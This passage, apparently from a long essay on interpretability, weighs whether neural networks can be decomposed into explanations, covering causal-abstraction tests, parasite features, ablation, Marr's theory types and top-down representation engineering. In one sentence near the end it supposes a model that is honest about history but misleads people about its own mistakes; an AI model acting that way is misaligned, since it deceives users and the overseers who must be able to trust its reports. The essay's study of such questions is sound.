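The strictest version of the test requires each intermediate result to have its own units. Trained networks often fail it because, as Saha and colleagues found, functions can occupy directions in the space of activations instead of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces get a "yes". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of units, but it fitted well once they rotated the space of activations. The test therefore has to allow some redescription of the network before matching begins, and most of the difficulties come from deciding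 how much.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like this pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

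The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit in it. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, or about 45,500 interpretations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass the swap test. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

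As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for the algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

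Researchers can find many decompositions of the same network partly because the test is lenient. A circuit that computes XOR by itself passes, even though the full network might not depend on it. Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies their network used for modular addition, and its performance collapsed. This is evidence that the network depended on those frequencies, which testing a circuit by itself cannot provide. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring researchers to give a causal justification for whatever they leave out of an explanation.

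The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because those tests took place inside the full network. However, XOR may be unusually easy to match. Apart from a little added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so there are few different swaps on which a wrong explanation could fail. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell from one gate to four, but not significantly after that. A more demanding task seems to allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why it would.

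### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem. They proved that if researchers may redescribe the activations in any way they like, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task. The proof needs some further assumptions, which are fairly mild:

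- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output; and
- the network has enough room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.

The rough reason is that if every input leaves a different pattern in a layer, a complicated enough map can work out the input from that pattern. The map can then, in effect, look up what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and put in whatever activations make the rest of the network give that answer, so the network passes the test because the map has found the answer.

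The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a complicated map, it matched untrained models, whose weights were random, with 100% accuracy, even though an untrained network does not use this or any other algorithm to do the task.

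Searle and Hilary Putnam had already raised this difficulty, arguing that if computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The usual reply was that a real computation must also have the right causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the new theorem is a stronger version of the argument, because the matches it guarantees do have the right causes and effects, at least for the swaps in question.

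### Restricting the match

An obvious response is to forbid complicated maps. If researchers may only rotate the activations, the map has little capacity to do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when they tested a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at different stages of training. Under simple maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, whereas a complicated map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage.

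But the restriction assumes that networks store information in directions, and some may not. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers, where the size of the activations indicates a symbol's position. Someone who allowed only rotations could miss such a mechanism. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify a preference for simple maps, and recommend deciding case by case.

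Simple maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Suppose one direction in a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses the first to set the second. In an invented example, "the man" has values of (−2, −1) on these two directions and "the woman" has (2, −1). The verb is plural only if the second number is positive, so both subjects correctly get "is".

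Now a researcher looks along the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading for "the man" is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2, and for "the woman" it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. To copy the woman's reading into the man's sentence, the researcher adds 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which gives (−0.56, 0.92). The second number is now positive, so the model continues "The man" with "are". The researcher has only connected two unrelated directions, but the result looks as though the model has a feature that makes verbs plural after women.

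The researchers produced this nonsensical feature in a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and then found a more plausible one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. A natural hypothesis is that the model has a feature for carrying the 1. This feature should be on for 27 + 64 and off for 18 + 11, so copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a pair of directions in which such swaps worked well, and many people would have concluded from this that the model carries the 1.

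The researchers then removed both directions, and the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 need a carry, so a model that had lost its only way of carrying should get a little over half the sums right. The directions could change the answer, but the model hardly depended on them. A proposed component should pass both a swap test, which shows what happens when someone sets the part to a certain value, and an ablation test, which shows whether the system depends on the part.

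### New inputs and short explanations

Another way to expose a false match is to test it on inputs that played no role in finding it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated map on sentences with new names, it failed. The map had learned how to handle particular names, while a model that tracked the order of names should do so for names in general. But they found that learned maps can also work on new examples of a familiar kind, so the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in some way that should not matter to the algorithm.

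Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their account. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the match is contrived, because researchers can still use the match to control the network, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People almost never want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen. If a child judges whether two pairs of faces show the same relation by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

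They also cite evidence that this helps in practice. Using only simple maps, Huang and colleagues found parts of language models that matched steps in an algorithm, and used those parts to predict whether the models would get variants of the task right. One task was to judge whether a price was between two numbers, and the variants gave the price in different currencies. The models tended to succeed when they handled the new question with the original algorithm.

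A preference for short explanations also helps rule out complicated maps, provided that the length of the map counts. A rotation can be described briefly, but a map that has to list what to do for each input is about as long as the list of answers, so combining it with an algorithm gives an explanation no shorter than that list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a related standard, that a good explanation compresses what it explains, though they add that compression is not enough, since zipping a file doesn't make it easier to understand.

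A simple explanation can even be worth keeping when it is slightly inaccurate. If a network adds every pair of numbers correctly except 36 and 59, for which it gives 85, a researcher could describe an algorithm that adds and call 85 a mistake. Or she could describe an algorithm with a special rule for 36 and 59, which would fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler description may explain more, and that without it we couldn't call 85 a mistake at all.

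An explanation's length helps rule out absurd matches, but it is poor evidence when the candidates are about equally simple. The competing explanations of the XOR network, for example, are all short, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more unit than its rival.

### When other parts take over

The carrying experiment relied on ablation, which can also mislead. *Parasite Features* notes that language models can compensate when they lose a component, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the component was unnecessary.

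Suppose a language model's score for "Paris" includes 4 points from one attention head and 1 point from another head in a later layer. When a researcher removes the first head, the later head adds 3 points instead of 1, so the total falls only from 5 to 3, and the first head seems to have contributed 2 points. If the researcher also holds the later head at its original value, the total falls to 1, which shows the first head's full contribution of 4. Both results are correct. The first measures how much the answer depends on the head when the rest of the network can adjust, and the second measures how much the head contributed in the intact network.

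Compensation of this kind begins only after the damage, but two parts can also do the same job all the time, like two lamps in a room where one would be enough to read by. Removing either has no visible effect, so an investigator who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Each of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may have been idle while the games were starting or may have had a substitute, and removing them one at a time could not show which.

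Neuroscientists have had to change their standards of evidence because different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, which they call degeneracy. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, they long regarded brain damage as the best evidence that a region is necessary for a function, but some now doubt that any function has a single region that is both necessary and sufficient. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* describes a proposal by Cathy Price and Karl Friston to classify functions by the smallest number of areas that must be lost before the function disappears. By analogy, if someone is reading by two lamps and either is bright enough alone, the number is 2, because both must go out before the person has to stop.

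This measure is sensible, but finding it requires removing parts in combination, and the chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs. The opposite problem is that damage in one place can disturb activity in distant places, even without a direct connection. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* argues that this undermines the common assumption that removing every element one by one must eventually reveal what each does. Removing more parts individually doesn't solve the problem, because each removal has the same limitation.

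Ablation is more informative when it has an effect that the hypothesis specifically predicts. If a pair of directions carries the 1 in addition, removing them should impair the model on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, but not on 18 + 11. Removing a backup for those directions as well should cause more errors on sums that need a carry. A general fall in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because damage to almost any important part could cause one.

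### One feature or several

Researchers have to decide how finely to divide a network, as well as whether each proposed part is real. The features they find with sparse autoencoders depend on the autoencoder's size. A larger dictionary of features often contains several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting.

A small invented example shows why a feature splits when the dictionary grows. A layer has two units, and its activations are (10, 1) for place names in France and (10, −1) for place names in Spain. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), which stands for place names in general and rebuilds both patterns as (10, 0), with an error of 1 in the second unit. With room for two features, each country can have its own direction, and the error disappears. Only one feature is active at a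 time in either case, so the penalty for active features hardly changes, and training will favour the split.

One feature for place names and a further feature for each country would also describe the same activations accurately. This description might be closer to how the network uses them, if some later layers respond to all place names and others only to the country. But it needs two active features for each name instead of one, so the autoencoder's penalty counts against it regardless of how the network uses the information.

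A system can have true decompositions at more than one level of detail, just as "bird" and "robin" are both real categories in zoology, and which level is useful depends on the question. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between dictionaries of different sizes, and that many regard this as a failure to find the true features. It would be a failure if there were only one correct level of detail.

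Researchers can test whether a distinction affects the network's output. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped one of Haiku's last-digit features for another, for instance, the model predicted a different year. A broader feature for "adding two numbers" would have missed the distinction between them. In the invented example, a researcher could swap the activations for France and Spain. If the model then names the wrong capital but still writes a grammatical sentence, an explanation of its geography needs both features, while an explanation of its grammar can treat them as one.

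### Natural joints

Plato compared good classification to a skilled butcher cutting an animal at its joints. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use the same image in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues object that using this image means assuming, without argument, that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what we want to explain.

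Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the idea of a single target. They argue that a network which generalises must have learned some of the world's structure, and that its internal computations already amount to an explanation of its answers, which researchers try to extract. On their view, an explanation that only matches the network's outputs is behaviourally faithful, but the faithfulness that matters also requires its intermediate steps to closely match the network's activations at each layer. The school method that Haiku gave when asked how it had added 36 and 59 would fail this test, although it produces the right answer.

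This demand is reasonable and rules out many false explanations. But activations are lists of numbers, while the steps of an explanation are statements like "the subtotal is 9". Comparing them requires a map from one to the other, which brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised. It is hard to claim that exactly one explanation matches the network without first specifying which maps are allowed.

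Williams and colleagues prefer pluralism. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. An activity treated as simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the next level down. They suggest judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect the best decomposition to depend on the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

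Differences of level cannot explain all the results. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, and still found explanations that differed on the algorithm or its location. They consider the possibility that this is harmless. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and few physicists worry about which is true. Some of the rival accounts of the XOR network may be equivalent in the same way. Others may both be correct because a network can compute the same thing in two places, much as people may have several routes for repeating a word.

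A pluralist can still call a decomposition false. Purposes determine which questions a decomposition has to answer, but they don't affect whether the answers are right, because a claim about a part's function is a claim about what would happen if the part were different. If the Donkey Kong transistor serves only that game, it should be irrelevant to every other program, and a program that needs the same adder will prove that claim wrong. Similarly, if Llama carries the 1 with a certain pair of directions, it should fail at carrying without them, but it can still carry when they are removed.

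The two sides disagree only about decompositions that pass every such test and still differ. Someone who believes in natural joints must hold that at most one of these is true, though it is not clear what evidence could show which. A pluralist can accept them all, but cannot then call any of them *the* way the network does the task. For most networks this disagreement does not yet arise, because researchers have run only a few of the tests that could distinguish the candidates.

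## Computations with no simpler description

Someone who tests a decomposition assumes that a correct one exists. Some systems may have none that is simpler than a complete account of everything that happens in them. David Marr considered this possibility in a 1977 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, before he set out his three levels of analysis in full. He distinguished two types of theory that research on an information-processing problem might produce.

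### Marr's two types of theory

A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what has to be computed, and why, without mentioning any particular algorithm. Addition has one, since the laws of arithmetic are the same for a child, a clerk with a card and a binary adder. Such a theory only has to be found once. In a Type 2 case, many processes act at the same time, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

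Strings of digits illustrate what "no simpler description" means. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described briefly as "01" written five hundred times. The results of a thousand coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

Marr gave protein folding as an example of a likely Type 2 case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many influences act on the chain as it moves. Only a few are decisive at any moment, and those few change over time. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs that might interact. A simplified theory could keep the 500 pairs that matter most often, but it would go wrong as soon as the fold depended on one of the others. The most promising studies at the time therefore simulated the whole process in detail until the chain settled.

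Many problems lie between the two types. Physicists can usually study electrical and gravitational forces separately because each normally acts independently of the other. In protein folding, several influences are about equally important at the same time.

A researcher who fails to find a Type 1 theory has not shown that none exists. Marr warned that a large, clumsy program can hide the few decisions that would have led to a clean theory among many trivial ones. Mathematics also gives a reason for caution, since no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given output.

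The opposite mistake is to accept a clean theory that is only a good approximation. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics, such as the proportion of dark points or how often two points a certain distance apart match. For instance, a row that repeats "black, white" and a row that repeats "black, black, white, white" are both half black, but neighbouring points never match in the first row and match half the time in the second. Julesz then found textures that differ in these statistics but look the same. Marr thought the true explanation was an untidy set of processes that group parts of an image, and that Julesz's theory often predicted their results. He suspected that English grammar might be a similar case.

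AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them. It bases its predictions on what it learned from known structures and on the sequences of related proteins, without simulating the moving chain. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together across species, those positions probably touch in the folded protein.

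AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without simulating every interaction. This doesn't show that folding has a Type 1 theory, because what AlphaFold learned is in millions of weights, and it predicts the chain's final shape, not how it folds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes that the patterns AI predicts in protein and DNA data are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight. But a clean theory may still be recoverable from the weights, and Amodei adds that recent interpretability research has begun to help.

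Researchers have recovered short descriptions from trained networks before. The 227,000 weights of the modular addition network looked like a Type 2 solution until Nanda and colleagues found the rotations. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a similar case in vision. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network had to work out which points in the two images came from the same point on an object, which is hard when many points look alike, such as on a fence with twenty identical posts. They traced the network's weights and found that it relied mainly on negative weights that suppress wrong matches, rather than on the more obvious method of looking for points that match.

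### A robot with 243 rules

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen give the example of a simulated robot, devised by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that is hard to understand even though nothing about it is hidden. The robot collects drink cans on a board of 10 by 10 squares. It has no memory and can see only its own square and the four next to it. Each of these five squares is empty, holds a can or is a wall, which gives 3⁵ = 243 situations. The robot's program is a list of 243 rules, one for each situation, and each rule specifies one of seven actions: move in one of four directions, move at random, try to pick up a can, or do nothing.

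There are 7²⁴³ possible programs, or about 10²⁰⁵. A genetic algorithm searches among them by imitating evolution:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. Run each program on several boards and score it, with higher scores for collecting more cans.
3. Pair the best programs, cut both lists of rules at a random point, and join the start of one to the end of the other.
4. Give each new program a 5% chance of a random mutation.
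5. Go back to step 2 with the new programs.

When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen ran this procedure, the best programs took about 800 generations to overtake one designed by a human. They eventually scored about 480 points, compared with 420 for the human-designed program.

The robot sometimes uses a can as a marker, moving off it without picking it up, which looks like a mistake. Suppose there are three cans in a row from west to east and the robot is on the middle one. If it picks up that can and then goes west for the next, it can no longer see the eastern can and has no memory of it, so it will probably collect only two. If it leaves the middle can, it can collect the western one, see the middle can beside it and go back. It then picks up the middle can, sees the eastern one and collects that too.

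Once much of the board is empty, the robot also sweeps it by following the walls, turning towards the centre when it detects a can, and then returning to the south wall. These descriptions are only approximate, because the marker strategy takes slightly different forms in different situations and neither strategy has a separate set of rules.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

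1. Someone understands a system only if they can correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different.
2. They can answer such questions only if the effects of a local change do not spread in ways they cannot follow. The system must therefore be modular under some description.
3. The robot is not modular in this sense, because the effect of changing one rule depends on many other rules.
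4. Therefore, an unaided person cannot understand how the rules produce the robot's success.

The three cans illustrate premise 3. Leaving the middle can gains the robot one can, because it collects three instead of two. But this depends on a second rule, that the robot goes east if its own square is empty and the only can it sees is to the east. If someone changes the second rule to "go north", the robot will collect the western can and then leave the other two behind. It ends up with one can instead of the two it would have collected by picking up the middle can first. The rule for leaving the middle can is unchanged, but it now loses the robot a can.

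### Has anyone shown that the robot has no modules?

The first two premises are plausible, but they make understanding depend on which question is asked. Anyone with the list of rules can work out by hand what the robot will do on a given board, and what it would do if one rule were different. The robot is as modular as the binary adder in this respect, since changing one rule leaves the other 242 as they were. Predicting how the change will affect the average score is difficult. The argument is therefore about why the robot is good at collecting cans, not why it makes a particular move.

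Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also report that the robot's average score collapses if someone adds a few walls in random places. This shows that its strategies depend closely on the board, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on each other. On an ordinary board the robot can meet only 128 of the 243 situations: 32 away from the walls, 64 beside one wall and 32 in a corner. It never has walls on opposite sides, for example, so selection could not improve the rules for that situation. Extra walls can create such situations, or make the robot behave in the middle of the board as if it were at the edge. A perfectly modular program that relied on the shape of the board could fail for the same reasons.

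The example is not enough to support premise 3. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen themselves hold that a system is beyond understanding only if it is not modular under any description, but they discuss only the individual rules and the strategies they could recognise. A change of description can make a large difference, as it did when Saha and colleagues looked at directions instead of units.

Although a list of rules can't be rotated, there are other ways to redescribe the robot. One is to count the board as part of the system. The can used as a marker is then a memory that some rules write to and others read or clear. If this division is right, the robot should still find the third can after an engineer replaces the marker with a small internal memory.

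A more systematic test would measure the interactions between rules by computer. Each of the 128 rules that matter has six alternatives, so there are 768 possible single changes and 292,608 possible pairs of changes to different rules. If the effect of a pair was usually the sum of the effects of its two changes, except within certain groups of rules, those groups would be modules like the rooms in Simon's building. If large interactions connected rules throughout the list, premise 3 would have much better support. Without such a test, the robot is only a plausible Type 2 case. It is also weak evidence of how common such cases are, because simulated evolution with a fixed goal tends to produce tangled designs.

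### Fodor on global processes

The robot is hard to analyse even though it uses very little information at a time, whereas Jerry Fodor thought human reasoning is hard to analyse because it can use so much. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress in explaining how people think and form beliefs, possibly because these processes are not modular. He summed this up as his First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science: the more global a mental process is, the less anyone understands it.

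A process is global in one sense if any piece of knowledge might be relevant to it. Someone wondering why their car is making a noise might draw on what they know about engines, last night's frost or the habits of mice. A process is global in another sense if its result depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which explanation makes the whole set simplest. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts such processes with perception. A visual illusion persists whatever the viewer believes, so psychologists can study perception without a theory of everything the viewer knows. Thinking cannot be studied this way, and Fodor considered it as mysterious as scientific discovery.

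Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, replies that psychologists have made massive advances on topics such as decision making and analogy since 1983. Higher processes may be messier than perception, but psychologists can still study them. These advances are good evidence against the pessimistic prediction. But psychologists can learn a great deal about the choices people make without knowing how people pick out the relevant facts from everything they know, which is the hardest part of the problem.

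Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, questions the reasoning behind the law, arguing that a global effect need not come from a global process. The temperature in Simon's building eventually evens out, although each cubicle exchanges heat only with its neighbours. Similarly, a person's beliefs might come to form a fairly simple whole through many small adjustments, none of which takes the whole into account. Wilson argues that only empirical work can settle the matter, and points to programs that reach good enough conclusions by approximate methods. He also quotes a later statement in which Fodor said that explaining these processes was not impossible in principle, but that some key ideas were missing.

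By Fodor's standard, almost everything a transformer does is potentially global, because any earlier text might affect the next token. Yet researchers have traced some of the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly because a network doesn't use everything it has access to at once. Only a tiny fraction of the features in Haiku's replacement model were active on any one token. Similarly, only a few of the interactions in Marr's protein matter at any moment. It may be possible to explain each answer briefly, even if no single brief explanation covers them all.

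Other findings fit Fodor's law better. Tracing did not give satisfying insight for most prompts, and the successes, such as naming a state capital or adding two numbers, draw on very little knowledge. Tracing also doesn't explain why the model attends to one place rather than another, which is close to the problem of relevance that worried Fodor. Researchers could test whether the law holds for networks by comparing how much of an answer they can explain when it depends on one sentence of a text and when it depends on fifty. If the law holds, they should be able to explain less of the answer that depends on fifty.

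### Describing activity with a few variables

Even if nobody can divide a system into component functions, there may be other ways to explain some of what it does. One is a dynamical description, which gives equations for how a few quantities change over time. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to a six-dimensional space.

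A network of two units shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step the units' new activations are

(*x*₁′, *x*₂′) = *z* × (0.8, 0.6), where *z* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

If the activations start at (10, 6), then *z* is 8. The next activations are (6.4, 4.8), so *z* falls by 30% to 5.6. It falls by 30% at every later step too, so this one number is enough to describe the whole network. Leaving aside random noise, the larger network's 25 million possible connections reduce to a table of 36 numbers that determines how six quantities affect one another.

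Such a description can explain how fast activity fades, where it settles and how the network recovers from a disturbance. It does not show what the six quantities contribute to a task. They might correspond to component functions, as the subspaces for motion and colour did in Saha and colleagues' networks, but finding that out takes a functional analysis. The description also applies only while the connections stay the same, so working out what happens when a particular unit fails requires the full table. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen ask whether scientists should settle for models with a few large-scale variables if the mind turns out not to be modular. They call these models instrumental, meaning that researchers value them for their predictions and do not claim that the variables are real parts.

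Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a few variables could ever describe how a brain does complicated tasks. Temperature and pressure are enough to make many predictions about a gas without tracking its atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. People who hope for a similar description of the brain often compare it to a gas, but each brain cell may be unique, and its present state may depend on events from any part of the animal's life. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model could be useful for something like eye movements, where the task is simple. But a language model that can name the capital of every country has to store the capitals somewhere, and a few equations can't hold that much information.

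### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording suggest explaining a network by its architecture, learning rule, objective and data instead. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. The trained network has millions of weights, and when Lillicrap and Kording wrote, nobody could say how it told a cat from a dog.

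One argument is that some tasks have short solutions and others do not. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go players have tried for centuries to write down what makes a good position, with little success. Any short list of rules omits many others, each of which would improve the player's game a little. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity. Everyday knowledge is even harder to summarize. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a person or a network has to learn them one by one.

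This argument gives good reason to think that no short text could replace a trained network, but weaker reason to think that the network has no simple organisation. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page, but one sentence can explain how to look something up in it. Likewise, the algorithm Vilas and colleagues describe for recalling facts is just as short however many facts the model has learned.

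Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a better way to describe trained networks. To pass their demanding test, a description would have to let people write a capable network directly, without training it. Researchers have done this for small parts of networks, such as curve detectors, which they rebuilt by hand. If this is impossible for networks that do complex tasks, Lillicrap and Kording would like someone to try to prove it.

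Explaining a network by its training can show why it has a capacity and how different data or a different objective would have changed that capacity, but not how the trained network exercises it. The explanation also relies most on the training data, which is the source of most of what the network learns and the hardest part to describe. The architecture, learning rule and objective fit on a few pages, but nobody could take in the training data of a large model.

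*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a more ambitious version, a mathematical theory of training that it names learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, this theory would mostly deal with overall quantities. One example is the scaling law, which relates a model's error to its size *N*:

error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

If *b* were 0.05, a model ten times as large would have about 11% less error. An engineer can use such a law without knowing about any circuit in either model. Researchers still have to measure *b*, because no theory reliably predicts it for realistic networks. Theorists have, however, worked out how to set up networks of different widths so that the best step size for training a small one also works for a large one. Engineers can then do their trial and error on the small network, which takes less computation.

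There is also evidence that networks with different architectures learn similar things. When researchers started several kinds of image generator from the same random noise, they produced nearly identical images. If such similarities are widespread, a theory of training and data could explain features of many networks at once.

The paper accepts that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. A scaling law may predict that a larger model will make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but not whether it carries the 1. The paper therefore compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology, and expects researchers to need all three. Grokking illustrates how they can work together. A theory of training might explain why the modular addition network eventually lost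 what it had memorised, but researchers knew that memorising and adding were separate mechanisms only because they had analysed the network's parts.

### Working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with a model's large-scale properties. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and living things, in which huge numbers of components interact. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

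Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that mechanistic interpretability has a poor record, and they judge its returns to be "roughly nonexistent". In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An earlier DeepMind team had spent months finding the components that did a particular task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were at best part of the explanation. "Roughly nonexistent" is too harsh even for 2025, given the nearly complete analysis of modular addition, and it is less accurate for later work, such as Bushnaq and colleagues' hand-edited weights. But those models were small, and the criticism is more justified for large ones.

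Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken them. In a simple version, a researcher averages a layer's activations over many honest answers and over many dishonest ones, then subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one. If the averages in a layer of two units are (6, 2) for honest answers and (3, 6) for dishonest ones, the difference is (3, −4). Adding half of this difference to new activations of (4, 5) gives (5.5, 3), which is closer to the honest average. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

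Engineers can use a pattern of this kind to change a model's behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. Finding the pattern doesn't explain what causes it or what later layers do with it. The model might not even normally rely on the pattern, as with the directions that seemed to carry the 1 in Llama.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that a short mechanistic explanation will leave out unusual cases, which no simple rule covers and which often pose the risks. But a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary, so it may leave out more of these cases. A model might be honest about history but mislead people about its own mistakes, and an average over many answers could hide the difference.

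Williams and colleagues answer the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist by arguing that no level of mechanism is the only real one. Meteorologists, for example, explain a thunderstorm by warm, moist air that rises and cools until its water vapour condenses, which releases heat and makes the air rise further. This is a mechanism with parts, activities and an order, although none of its parts is a molecule. The comparison with meteorology therefore supports looking for mechanisms at a higher level, not giving up the search. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that organisation matters more than individual components, but a mechanistic explanation has to describe organisation too.

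Even given this reply, some networks may have no level at which their mechanisms are simple enough to be useful, whereas a thunderstorm has recognisable parts that last long enough for meteorologists to study. If a network's computation is of Type 2, describing it at a higher level may lose accuracy without making the description simpler. Researchers can check this by intervening on the higher-level parts they propose. If a direction controls honesty, strengthening it should make the model more honest on subjects and in languages that weren't used to find it. If it works only for questions like the original ones, and every new subject needs its own correction, the list of corrections may be as long as the description it was meant to replace.

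## Limits set by human understanding

People may fail to understand a system even if it has separable parts. They may be unable to find the parts, have no concept for what a part does, or lose track when thinking about many parts at once. These failures depend on the investigator, so someone with a better memory, more colleagues or a faster computer might succeed with the same system.

### A program with three million elements

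In 1988 Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, estimated how large a computer program would have to be to model a whole human mind:

| Kind of element | Number |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General facts | 100,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Memories of particular events | 2,000,000 |
| Visual patterns, such as faces and written characters | 200,000 |
| Sounds and other sensory patterns | 200,000 |
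| Movements | 200,000 |

The number of memories is based on assuming that a person learns something new every minute. Seventy years contain about 37 million minutes. If the person spends a third of them in dreamless sleep and forgets nine-tenths of what they learn in the rest, a little over two million memories remain.

The total is about three million elements, though Cherniak allowed that it might be as high as 10 million. Each element would take many lines of code. If 10 million elements took 100 program statements each, the program would have a billion statements, 100 times the 10 million lines that planners expected for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield of the 1980s. Even three million elements would make it 30 times as large. The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel on the missile software, arguing that it would not be trustworthy.

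Size alone would not make such a program impossible to check. A disk can hold far more than the programs on it, but a manufacturer can test it by sampling because its parts are largely independent. Cherniak argued that a mind's program would be much harder to test, for several reasons:

- It would branch. Each yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible routes, so 30 decisions in a row allow more than a billion.
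- Its parts would be interconnected. Beliefs draw on one another, so one error could spread almost anywhere.
- It would be improvised, a patchwork of special-purpose procedures with no general principles from which anyone could prove it correct.
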